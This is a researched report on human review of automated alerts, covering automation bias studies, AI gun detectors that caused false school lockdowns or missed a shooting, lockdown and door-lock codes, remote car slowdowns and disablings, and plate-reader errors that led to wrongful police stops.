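Correlation can also arise because the reviewer trusts the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual division into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A reviewer who accepts a clarinet because it has a green box around it makes an error of commission. If her screens are blank, she will make errors of omission however alert she is.

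In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues simulated drone strikes in two experiments. They briefly showed participants a series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one image again without its mark. Participants decided whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in about 58 percent of cases in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, and their final answers only about half the time.

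Participants had to decide after the images had disappeared, so they had only a fading memory to check the robot's confident judgement against. An operator in a monitoring centre can keep looking at the picture. She also faces a different kind of pressure, because participants in a simulation know that nobody will die.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a broader test with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make reviewers worse if it gives them confidence in the tool without teaching them where it fails.

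Newer work has made the evidence more mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups made the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, significantly more often. The 9 percent appears to be a share of all trials, including those with correct advice, so people who received wrong advice followed it more often than that. It therefore cannot be compared with Holbrook's 58 and 67 percent, which count only disagreements. The experiment covered only errors of commission.

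The strength of automation bias in a study depends on who takes part. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who were paid by the task and had no stake in the questions they were asked, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Studies in which experts did work resembling their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

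Monitoring centres differ from all these experiments in that the machine's alerts are nearly always wrong. Omnilert's reviewers dismiss 96 of every 100 flagged objects, so habit should push them towards rejecting the next one. Human factors researchers call this disuse, and frequent false alarms are a common cause. The fear of missing a gun, which Omnilert calls "the worst possible outcome", pushes the other way. Nobody can tell from a drone simulation which influence is stronger during a quiet shift.

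Known ways of reducing over-reliance fit this job imperfectly. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that it helps to make people decide before they see the machine's recommendation, but Holbrook's participants did this and still gave way. Reviewers in a monitoring centre also know that the software flagged every picture they receive, so hiding the score and the green box would achieve little on its own. A vendor would also have to mix in pictures that the software had not flagged, some with guns and some without, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. This would give reviewers a reason to look hard at each picture, and their answers would show how often they mistake harmless objects for guns and how often they dismiss real guns.

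### Does oversight legitimise bad tools?

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks that requirements for human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued, citing research, that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and rarely notice which is which. Because the policies assume otherwise, Green argues, they legitimise tools that an agency could not defend on their own merits. The reviewer's presence gives everyone a false sense of security, and the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

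Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the plan goes to the public for review and approval. He doesn't conclude that they should remove the human reviewer.

People who run school security systems generally reply that review fails when it is done badly. Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, told SecurityInfoWatch that many false alarms may come from schools that "call out the cavalry" before anyone has checked the data carefully. On this view, review works if reviewers have training, enough time, evidence beyond the flagged image, and real authority to refuse.

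Some evidence suggests that training helps. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, although people who get into West Point differ from the public in many ways besides training. In a district next to Baltimore County that runs the same software, a security official reported no false alarms as serious as the one at Kenwood and credited sending alerts to trained security staff instead of principals, though this is one official's account of his own programme. In Baltimore County, investigators were told that administrators had received in-person training but could not verify it because nobody produced attendance logs.

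Giving the reviewer enough time is harder. ZeroEyes markets its speed, and a reviewer who decides within five seconds cannot telephone the school. The Baltimore County staff who cancelled the Kenwood alert took one to two minutes. The industry talk that Midches recaps suggested locking the door immediately and without fuss, then checking the detection and unlocking the door if the check finds nothing. This gives the reviewer time to think while the people inside have some protection. It works better for a single door than for a call to the police, which nobody can quietly take back.

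Human review is weakest at providing independent evidence. Reviewers who look at the same image are all exposed to its flaws, while a second camera or a teacher in the corridor may not be. ZeroEyes uses other camera angles only where they exist. A school district would therefore probably gain more from a second view than from a second reviewer, even though the reviewer is easier to buy.

The filtering figures count against Green's first step, because they show that reviewers use their authority to refuse. Omnilert's staff reject 96 of every 100 suggestions from the software, and the district's staff rejected nearly all of the rest. The figures don't show whether the staff refuse at the right moments. A cancellation also has authority only if everyone who received the alert obeys it, and the refusals did not prevent the police response at Kenwood.

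Green's second step holds up better. Omnilert's account of the radio interview presents a 96 percent dismissal rate as a success for the technology and quotes the inspector general as saying the system "works 100% of the time". ZeroEyes says its human monitoring sets it apart from competitors. After the students sued, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that the episode was "exactly why human review matters". On this reasoning, a software mistake counts in the product's favour as long as a person catches it, and the software's own error rate goes unmentioned.

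The order of events in Baltimore County also supports his proposal. The district introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024, paying $560,000 a year for the monitoring service. The inspector general's figures on how well the review worked came out in November 2025, after police had handcuffed a student.

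## Locking down a building

Many American schools follow the Standard Response Protocol, in which a lockdown means that people lock the doors, turn off the lights, stay out of sight and keep silent. This is meant to put time and distance between them and a violent intruder until help arrives (Densley, 2026, *Students are taught to hide in closets and under tables*). In a lockout, which is milder, staff secure the outer doors and lessons can continue (Walsh, 2026, *School Lockdowns Are Common*). Software can lock an electric door, but somebody in each classroom still has to move the children out of sight and keep them quiet.

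### From the alert to the locked door

Most camera systems hold an alert until a reviewer has looked at it. A confirmed alert, or any alert in a school that has turned review off, can trigger four steps.

1. The notification platform, software that stores whom to contact and how, sends texts, app messages and desktop pop-ups to staff. It also passes the alert to other building systems.
2. The access-control system locks the doors and refuses ordinary key cards, as in the invented school. Magnets that hold corridor doors open can let go, so that the doors swing shut. Wired locks respond almost at once. Battery-powered wireless locks may sleep between check-ins to save power, which can delay the command by several seconds.
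3. Loudspeakers, strobe lights and screens announce the lockdown.
4. The police get a phone call, or a message appears directly in the dispatcher's queue.

Current products can run all four steps without a person. The gunshot sensors in Sheridan, Colorado, do the first three, and those in High Point, North Carolina, request officers. Camera systems usually need a person at one step. Undark describes a process in which a remote operator validates the image and the alert then goes to the police automatically, so the operator makes the last human decision before officers set out. Matthews reports that Omnilert's system can also notify chosen officers directly. Igbonoba reports that reviewers at another company, VOLT AI, watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment, then decide whether to alert the school or the authorities.

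Many classroom doors have no electric lock, so the teacher has to turn a key or press a button. On older locks, the keyhole is on the corridor side. At Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, a teacher pulled an outside door shut before the gunman reached it, but the door did not lock and he walked in, according to the Texas House of Representatives' investigation.

### Why people inside can still get out

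Electric locks differ in what they do when the power fails. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so a power cut unlocks it. A fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked from the outside during a power cut. People inside can still leave, because the handle or push bar pulls back the latch mechanically. Fail-secure locks therefore suit a lockdown better. Magnetic locks, which hold the door shut with an electromagnet, are always fail-safe and block people on both sides.

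Most American school doors fall under the International Building Code or the Life Safety Code (NFPA 101), model codes that states and cities adopt, often with changes. Section 1010.2 of the 2021 building code requires that people be able to open exit doors from the inside "without the use of a key or special knowledge or effort". Section 7.2.1.5 of the Life Safety Code has much the same rule. A lockdown may therefore stop people from entering, but generally not from leaving.

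Section 1010.2.8 of the building code allows schools to use classroom locks meant to keep intruders out, provided that the door still opens from the inside like any other exit door and that someone with a key or other approved means can unlock it from the corridor. It also allows remote operation of these locks, and the permission does not depend on whether a person or software sends the command. The Life Safety Code's chapters on schools add that a teacher must be able to lock the door without opening it, so that she does not have to step into the corridor, and that the release must be between 34 and 48 inches above the floor.

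Magnetic locks on exit doors must meet extra conditions. Under section 1010.2.12 of the building code, a sensor must unlock the door when someone approaches from inside, and a button beside the door must cut power to the lock for at least 30 seconds. The door must also unlock when the power fails or the fire alarm sounds.

### A fire alarm during a lockdown

The two systems hardly conflict on a door with an ordinary latch, because people can push their way out while the door stays locked from the outside. With a magnetic lock, the fire alarm releases the door in both directions, so an attacker outside can walk in. The Life Safety Code reduces this risk by not requiring such doors to unlock when somebody pulls a manual fire alarm, though they must unlock when a detector or sprinkler sets off the alarm.

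A harder problem is that people are supposed to leave the building during a fire alarm but hide during a lockdown. In 1998 one of two boys who attacked a middle school near Jonesboro, Arkansas, pulled the fire alarm to draw people outside, where both boys shot at them. At Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, gunfire set off the fire alarm, and students on the third floor came out of their classrooms into the gunman's path. The American fire alarm code, NFPA 72, allows an emergency voice message to take priority over the fire alarm if a risk analysis supports it. A school that installs automatic lockdown therefore needs to decide beforehand which message plays when both systems go off.

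### Shut out, or shut in with the attacker

When a lockdown starts, a student in a toilet or on the playing field may find every door locked, and staff inside may have orders not to open them. Locks that reject ordinary key cards also shut out teachers in the corridor, and police who don't have an override card.

Locked outer doors do little against an attacker who belongs in the building. WLRN's *Active Shooter Drills May Not Stop A School Shooting* (2019) reports that the US Secret Service studied 41 attacks by current or recent students between 2008 and 2017. Even a student who starts outside may be let in. In Dallas in 2025, a classmate opened a locked side door for a student who then shot and wounded four people, according to Blad. Outsiders can also break in. In October 2026, an attacker shot through the locked doors of an elementary school in Bend, Oregon, and killed three children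 and a teacher, authorities said.

The rule that classroom doors must unlock from the corridor exists partly because an attacker can lock himself in with his victims. The same risk is an argument against improvised barricades, which may hold a door more firmly than a lock but also keep rescuers out.

### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes flagged a figure in a corridor of Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Police received a description of a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". They arrived within minutes, and the school went into lockdown.

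The Washington Post reports, from the police record, that an officer searched classrooms but found nobody and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. He went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy with a clarinet. The boy had dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed day and said he had not realised how he was holding the instrument. Police took no further action. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) adds that he was wearing a tactical vest, a detail the school's message to families left out.

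The principal told families about "an automated system that detects potential threats" and wrote that the boy's behaviour "triggered the Code Red to activate". Wilkins also describes the alert as the trigger in *AI Sends School Into Lockdown*. A parent who defended the system told WKMG that "a professional thought the school should go into lockdown". None of these accounts identifies who, if anyone, pressed a button at the school.

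Sam Alaimo of ZeroEyes said, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He said the image strongly resembled a shooter about to act, and that sending police was better than not sending them. The superintendent said the system had worked as intended.

Nobody disputes that the object was a clarinet, so Alaimo defends only the decision, and the defence is partly persuasive. A person in camouflage who seems to aim a long object at a door is much more alarming than a student with a crisp packet, and a reviewer who sees only that picture could reasonably raise the alarm. But the school knew that it was a dress-up day, and a closer look at the footage was enough to suggest an instrument. The error was to act before anyone had considered the picture alongside what the school knew.

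Whether to dispatch when in doubt depends on how many false alarms occur for each real gun. The district pays $250,000 for its subscription but gave reporters no figures on confirmed threats, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*.

### The detector that Hempfield switched off

Hempfield Area High School, near Pittsburgh, tried a system designed to detect weapons even when they are hidden. Wi-AI, from the Carnegie Mellon University spinout CurvePoint, uses small sensors near the entrances to measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. When the disturbance resembles one that a weapon would cause, the software can text or email staff or post a warning on a dashboard. It was not meant to lock anything by itself. Designated staff investigate the alerts, a district official explained in CBS News' *How AI technology could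 help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*.

The school board approved the agreement in December 2025. Installation was free, but for the first three years the district would pay $60,000 a year for monitoring and analysis, TribLive reported. The district planned to introduce the system in late September 2026, then put it on hold, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*.

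By mid-November, Hempfield's high school in Pennsylvania had switched off CurvePoint's AI weapons detector. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the software had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment. The district will get its money back.

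During installation, Smith had claimed 95 percent accuracy and a false positive rate of about 4 percent, and had called these "great numbers". Even if they had held up, those rates would have been poor for a school entrance. If 1,500 people walk in each morning and the software wrongly flags 4 percent of them, staff have about 60 bags to search before lessons start. If one entry in 100,000 involves a gun, there are about 4,000 false alarms for every gun.

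The same problem affects walk-through scanners. FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program after long lines* reports that two high schools in the Florida county stopped a trial in April 2026 after ten days of long queues and false alarms over laptops, scissors and water bottles. The superintendent said they stopped it to avoid disrupting exams. Students said staff had sometimes turned the detectors off to keep the queue moving, which removes the protection when most people are entering.

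Hempfield can fairly be counted as a successful pilot because it kept its existing OpenGate walk-through detectors throughout, found the fault before relying on the new system, and did not send police to respond to anyone's water bottle.

### Antioch High School

On the morning of 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville went into a restroom, posted photographs online and, according to news reports, began a livestream. He then walked to the cafeteria and opened fire, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another before killing himself. Omnilert's software missed his pistol and raised no alert, so nobody had an alert to review and no machine acted against him.

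The district, which had signed a two-year, $1 million contract in 2023, blamed the position of the cameras. Omnilert gave a fuller account in a statement printed in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. The district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria, which pointed at a different part of the room. The company believes the boy kept the gun hidden until he started shooting. The same camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns, which Omnilert cites as proof that the system worked.

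District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert says the camera faced the wrong way. Turning the camera or switching on more cameras could help if direction was the problem, but if it was distance, the software may need closer cameras than a school is likely to have. The software's alert on the police shows that it could recognise a gun in that camera's view, but not that it would have detected a pistol across a crowded room.

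Even perfect detection would probably not have saved the people who were shot in those 17 seconds. If the software had recognised the gun as he drew it and a reviewer had confirmed it in five seconds, the doors would have locked with the victims and the gunman in the same room. The lock would have protected people elsewhere if he had gone looking for them. Finding the weapon earlier would have required a search at the entrance, and critics of the district say an ordinary metal detector would probably have found it.

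NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that the district began a trial of Evolv's walk-through scanners at Antioch days after the shooting. The district has since put them in all its middle and high schools and extended Omnilert's software to more cameras. The student who survived, Antonyous Henin, is suing Omnilert.

### What lockdowns do to students and staff

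Lockdowns are much more common than shootings. According to a Washington Post analysis, more than 4.1 million students went through at least one lockdown in the 2017–18 school year. In a Pew Research Center survey (2024), 23 percent of all teachers and 34 percent of high school teachers said their school had locked down in 2022–23 because of a gun or the suspicion of one.

A study by Keith Hullenaar and colleagues, published in October 2026, covered about 10,000 children, mostly aged 12 or 13. Walsh reports that about 8 percent had been through a real lockdown in the past year, and another 12 percent had been through one earlier. Children in poorer districts and neighbourhoods reported more lockdowns. The sample under-represented rural areas, so the national rate may differ.

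That study counted the children who go through lockdowns but did not measure the effects on them, and few researchers have studied the effects of real lockdowns. In *School Lockdowns Impacted Millions of Kids Last Year, New Study Finds* (Taylor, 2018), the child psychiatrist Steven Schlozman says there is very good evidence that children close to frightening events, such as those that trigger lockdowns, risk lasting symptoms, including depression, anxiety and poor sleep. That evidence is about frightening events in general, so it does not show how much harm a 20-minute lockdown does when the alarm is false, as with the clarinet, although children hiding in a dark room do not know that it is false.

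Researchers know more about drills. A 2025 National Academies report found that some drill practices harm children's mental, emotional and behavioural health. According to Densley, the evidence is mixed on whether drills make students feel prepared or frightened. There is even less evidence on staff. Surveys count how many teachers go through lockdowns but provide little information about the effects.

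False alarms may also weaken the response to a real attack. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network told The Washington Post that they risk "alarm fatigue". In Uvalde, where people sent the alerts, the Texas investigation found that the district had issued nearly 50 lockdown or security alerts in about three months, mostly because of police chases nearby, and that staff had come to treat them with less urgency.

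The evidence that lockdowns save lives comes mostly from individual attacks. The Parkland gunman never entered a classroom, and the people he shot inside the rooms were in his line of sight through the glass in the doors. Densley credits both the lockdown and a principal who tackled the gunman with preventing further violence at Pauls Valley High School in Oklahoma in April 2026, but nobody can separate the two effects. In the Secret Service study, 68 percent of the attacked schools already had lockdown procedures, but this does not show that lockdowns fail, because the study could not measure how many more people would have died without them.

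The same study found that 83 percent of attacks ended within five minutes. This is the best argument for faster locking, since a lockdown that takes three minutes to begin starts after most of the danger has passed. The argument equally supports a panic button that any teacher can press.

### Whether detection has prevented an attack

No public evidence shows that AI gun detection has stopped a school shooting, and Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in real settings. But SecurityInfoWatch reports that one district's system identified six real firearms, and Blad describes the March 2026 arrest of a 17-year-old in Nashville after a detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack. Removing a loaded gun from a school is a benefit in itself, but it prevents an attack only if the student meant to shoot someone.

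Vendors and their school customers argue that one prevented massacre would justify many false alarms, and that no security measure has to work alone. David Wrzesinski, the safety director of a Texas district, told Igbonoba that no guard can watch a camera as consistently as software, and that he hopes to catch a gunman on the perimeter before the first shot. Students from Apalachee High School in Georgia, where a shooting killed four people in 2024, told legislators that detection systems made them feel safe at school.

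Critics reply that the systems cost money that schools could spend on counselling or on acting on threats. Antioch is a strong example for them, because the gunman had a history of threats and the school had recently suspended him for threatening a student with a box cutter. Critics also object that each alert gives a police officer a reason to search a student. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer, told Undark that the detectors are "probable-cause generating machines". More sensitive settings also produce more alarms. A school district in Utica, New York, raised the sensitivity of its Evolv scanners after they missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and the rate of false alarms doubled, according to a federal complaint described in Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*.

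The disagreement is about how often an early alert would change the outcome of an attack, and how many needless lockdowns would occur for each alert that did. Nobody collects the data to answer either question. No federal agency tracks the use of AI detectors, and Hullenaar told Walsh that he does not know why nobody tracks lockdowns. He and his colleagues suggest adding questions about them to existing federal surveys. If the surveys also covered what triggered each lockdown and whether there was a weapon, districts could compare detectors with panic buttons and phone calls before buying either.

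## Disabling or stopping a vehicle

Unlike a school building in lockdown, a car may be travelling at 70 miles an hour when the command to disable it arrives. Mistakenly cutting power to a car in traffic can therefore do much more harm than mistakenly keeping a parked car from starting. It also matters who checks beforehand that the system has identified the right car.

### Slowing a stolen car from a distance

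General Motors has offered a remote slowdown through OnStar, its connected-car service, since the 2009 model year. The owner starts the process by reporting the theft to the police and asking OnStar for help. *Remote Ignition Block and Stolen Vehicle Slowdown*, a product notice for police forces, describes what can happen next:

1. OnStar finds the car by GPS and gives the police its location.
2. OnStar sends a signal that blocks the ignition. The engine keeps running, but once the thief turns it off, it will not start again.
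3. If the car is moving and conditions are safe, the police can ask OnStar to send another signal that slows it gradually.

Before a slowdown, officers confirm that they have the car in sight, so they can check that it is the right car and that traffic leaves it room to slow down. An OnStar adviser then sends the signal, and the engine loses power, much as if the driver had lifted a foot off the accelerator. The steering and brakes still work, so the driver can pull over.

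Software does not score anyone in this process, and a person takes the last step. The most likely mistake is a false theft report, for example when a relative has borrowed the car, and the officers following the car cannot tell that the report is false.

The police use the slowdown rarely. *OnStar Celebrates Five Years of Stolen Vehicle Slowdowns* (Schmitz, 2013) gives GM's count of nearly 250 in five years, with five to seven a month by the end of that period. OnStar had by then located more than 59,000 stolen vehicles in 17 years, or about 3,500 a year. If that average still held, police were asking for a slowdown in roughly one in 50 of these cases. GM counted the slowdowns that helped to stop a thief but gave no figure for crashes or for wrong cars, so the count is weak evidence of safety. The fair comparison, though, is with police chases, which kill several hundred people a year in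 the United States.

### Starter interrupters and the USASF case

A lender's starter interrupter prevents a car from starting based on the borrower's payment record. It can do so wrongly only if the record is wrong or the lender breaks its own rules. Both happened on a large scale at USASF Servicing, a car-loan company in Georgia.

*Opinion and Order* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, describes USASF's rules. USASF treated a borrower as in default after one missed payment. For the first four days, the device beeped for ten seconds whenever the driver turned the car on or off, and on the fifth day USASF disabled the car. USASF was not supposed to use the device if the borrower had promised to pay.

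In August 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued USASF. It alleged at least 7,500 wrongful disablings and more than 71,000 wrongful warning tones since 2016. At least 5,200 of the disablings affected borrowers who were not in default or had promised to pay. USASF disabled cars another 1,500 times after explicitly telling the borrowers it would not.

USASF had already admitted the 7,500 and 71,000 figures to the regulator, and blamed programming errors, miscommunication between systems and human error. The court record does not show how many of the wrongful disablings software caused and how many employees caused. It also does not give the total number of times USASF used the devices, so an error rate cannot be calculated from it.

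The beeps were meant as a warning, which should help catch mistakes because a borrower who has paid can call and complain. This safeguard often failed, as the 1,500 broken promises show. In those cases, the borrower had reached someone at the company who agreed not to disable the car, but the device disabled it anyway.

USASF waited until a borrower was 60 days late before it sent anyone to repossess the car, and it admitted 78 wrongful repossessions, about one for every hundred wrongful disablings. Disabling a car is cheaper because a starter interrupter needs only a signal, whereas repossession requires a recovery agent to find the car. This let the company act 55 days earlier and against far more people.

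USASF filed for liquidation three weeks after the CFPB sued and never defended the case. In August 2024 the court found it liable by default, which means the judge took the CFPB's factual allegations as admitted. CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*, a summary of the case, gives the final judgment of November 2024 as a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million in relief for consumers. The relief also covers insurance overcharges and other practices unrelated to disabling cars. Consumers can collect from a company in liquidation only what its estate can pay, though the CFPB can also compensate victims from a fund of penalties it collects.

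### Cars that judge their own drivers

The order from Congress that NHTSA has yet to carry out, Section 24220 of the 2021 US infrastructure law, would put the decision inside the car. The technology can work in one of two ways, or both:

- it monitors how a person drives, identifies whether the driver may be impaired, and prevents or limits the car's operation if so;
- it detects a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit, 0.08 percent in the provision that the law refers to, and prevents or limits operation.

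In both cases the system must be accurate and passive, so the driver does not have to blow into a tube or press anything. The phrase "prevent or limit" is broad enough that a car that won't start would qualify, and one that restricts its speed might too.

Opponents call this a kill switch, but the law does not provide for officials to turn off a car remotely. The car's own software would decide, and no federal agency could log in and disable the car, according to Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes articles by law firms. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rebuts social media posts that predicted such switches within months.

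But the critics' argument that the car's software would decide without a human is stronger than their slogan. Mondaq notes that the law provides no way for a driver to challenge a lockout, no maximum waiting time and no human review. OnStar's slowdown has a remote switch that two sets of people can refuse to use, whereas a car that complied with Section 24220 could have no remote switch and nobody for the driver to appeal to.

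The law also does not specify who may see the data. A camera that monitors a driver's eyes collects information that insurers, employers or the police might want. Mondaq describes the constitutional position on police access as unsettled.

In January 2026 Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, proposed an amendment that would have barred spending on Section 24220. The House rejected it on 22 January by 164 votes to 268 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026), in roll call 43 (Bill Sponsor, 2026). Mondaq gives the tally as 229 to 201, but also reports that 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats opposed the amendment, which adds up to 268.

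The wrong tally comes from November 2023, when the House rejected a similar Massie amendment by 229 to 201, according to The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate* (2023). That amendment had 199 Republican votes, but only 160 Republicans backed Massie in 2026, according to NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026). A separate repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, has stalled.

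### Why there is no rule yet

NHTSA was supposed to issue its rule by 15 November 2024. The law lets the agency delay for up to three years if a standard cannot meet the general requirements for vehicle safety rules, provided it explains the delay to Congress every year. In its February 2026 report, NHTSA says it is committed to issuing the rule but gives no date.

Accuracy is the main obstacle, because a detector would have to work on 227 billion trips a year. Testing is another, because a safety standard has to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know whether a car will pass before selling it. NHTSA has therefore built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, to test every sensor with the same exhalation. The agency also wants to measure how conditions inside a car affect the readings, but no production car has a passive alcohol sensor to test.

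The third obstacle is deciding what the car should do once it has detected a drunk driver. If the car detects alcohol before it moves, NHTSA thinks that preventing or limiting movement is likely to work. The agency is much more cautious about a car already on the road, because stopping in a lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences".

Which of these situations arises depends partly on the technology. A breath or touch sensor can give a reading while the car is parked. A system that looks for swerving can detect a problem only after the driver has started to swerve, when the car is already in traffic. The second kind may well be cheaper for manufacturers, since many cars already have cameras and steering sensors that detect drowsiness.

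Under the rule from the section on thresholds, stopping a car in a lane requires a higher probability of impairment than refusing to start it. Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs a sober driver $20 in lost time and a correct one prevents $1,300 of harm, the earlier estimate for an average impaired trip. Refusing is then worthwhile if the probability of impairment is above 20 / (20 + 1,300), or 1.5 percent. If stopping in a lane adds $200 of expected crash damage, whether or not the driver is impaired, a wrongful stop costs $220 and a correct one prevents only $1,100, so the threshold rises to 220 / (220 + 1,100), or about 17 percent. The $20 and $200 are invented, but any risk from the stop itself raises the threshold, because it makes mistakes more expensive and correct stops less useful.

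A milder response avoids much of this. NHTSA is studying a dashboard warning light for alcohol impairment. The light could do little harm to a sober driver, but a drunk driver could ignore it.

Ignition interlocks make a driver blow into a device before the engine will start, and NHTSA calls them proven for people convicted of drunk driving. They act before the car moves, measure alcohol directly, and are used for a group in which drunk driving is far more common than among drivers in general. The law calls for a system that does the same job for all drivers without their noticing it, which is a much harder problem.

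Drunk drivers cause enough deaths to justify the effort. In 2023, 12,429 Americans died in crashes involving at least one driver over the legal alcohol limit, about 30 percent of all road deaths. While the rule is pending, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to make features against impaired driving part of the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to fit them.

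### When a plate alert becomes a forced stop

When a plate reader flags a vehicle, police officers stop it, so a person always takes the last step. In three well-documented cases, the officers had evidence in front of them that the alert was wrong.

**Plymouth, Minnesota.** Joel Feder's plate, 34 10 DTM, matched a hotlist entry for 34 DTM that was meant for a different plate. Jaguar Land Rover lends cars to journalists under New Jersey manufacturer plates, which have two small digits between larger characters. One of these plates, 34 03 DTM, went missing at a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The company reported the loss to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, and on 24 June the plate was entered in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI's national database for police. The entry left out the small digits and listed the plate as stolen.

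*Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* (Hoggard, 2026) dates the Plymouth alerts to 26 and 28 June. According to Feder's *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*, the police kept losing him because he parked in his garage. On the 28th a camera detected the car turning in to a Kohl's department store, and officers waited for him and his wife to come out. As he reversed out of his space, four police cars boxed him in while a drone flew overhead.

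The officers had their hands on their guns but did not draw them. One patted Feder down. A check of the car's identification number found no problem, but the officers still believed the plates were stolen. They understood what had happened after one of them spent about ten minutes on the phone with Jaguar Land Rover. The whole stop took about an hour. An officer told Feder that colleagues in Minneapolis would have drawn their guns, and that police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week.

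The police had a clear photograph of the plate that showed the 10. Feder saw the photograph on an officer's phone during the stop. Comparing it with the alert would have shown that the two did not match, although an officer unfamiliar with New Jersey manufacturer plates might not have understood the small digits.

Flock maintains that its software did its job. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* (2026) quotes its communications chief, Joshua Thomas: "It was asked, can you find this? And it did find that." In this view, the person who typed in too few characters made the mistake.

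That explanation is incomplete, because the characters 34DTM do not appear in a row in 3410DTM, and an ordinary text search for one would not find the other. The software must have dropped the small digits when it read the plate, or skipped them when it compared the plate with the list. Feder first thought that the cameras had not registered them. He later told The Drive that the system had detected them but had not been instructed to take them into account, and Flock's chief executive agreed that it was not a misread. Either way, the designers had chosen to allow a looser match, and the alert did not show officers that the match was partial. Jalopnik argues, reasonably, that the police would have come in less force if they had known.

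Flock also told CBS News that an alert should be one part of an investigation and not the whole basis for a stop (*Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop*, 2026). The advice is sound, but Plymouth police had little beyond two alerts, both of which came from the same faulty entry.

The entry was still wrong in mid-July, more than two weeks after Plymouth police had worked out the problem. Tim Esterdahl, who runs a website about pickup trucks, was driving home in a Range Rover Sport with the plate 34 08 DTM when an officer pulled him over in Scotts Bluff County, Nebraska. He had read about Feder's stop and could explain the mistake quickly (Esterdahl, 2026, *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop*). The section on cancellation covers how wrong records are corrected.

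The stop took 90 minutes anyway, in 98-degree heat. The officer soon accepted that the car was probably not stolen, but he could not find its identification number in the police database. Manufacturers' press cars have never been sold or registered in the usual way, so their numbers are often missing. Esterdahl showed him insurance papers, ownership documents and a letter of authorisation, but the officer kept checking. The missing record prolonged the Nebraska stop even though the car was legitimate, whereas in Plymouth a clean result had helped to calm things down.

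A replacement plate for Esterdahl's car had reached the regional fleet office the day before. Esterdahl thinks the officer did exactly what he should have done.

**Toledo, Ohio.** The worst outcome of the three cases followed a real misreading. On 11 April 2024 a Flock camera read the final 7 on Brandon Upchurch's plate, JLL 7637, as a 2 and flagged his pickup as stolen. Toledo's rules require officers to compare the plate with the alert by eye. According to Atlanta Black Star's *Ohio Cops Sic Dog on Innocent Black Man* (2025), Officer Adrian Wilson read the plate to a dispatcher and called for backup even after the dispatcher told him it was not the stolen one.

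Officers ordered Upchurch out of the truck. He got out, began to walk away and refused to lie on the ground. Wilson then released a police dog, which bit him and pulled him down. After hospital treatment, Upchurch went to jail on charges of resisting arrest and obstructing official business.

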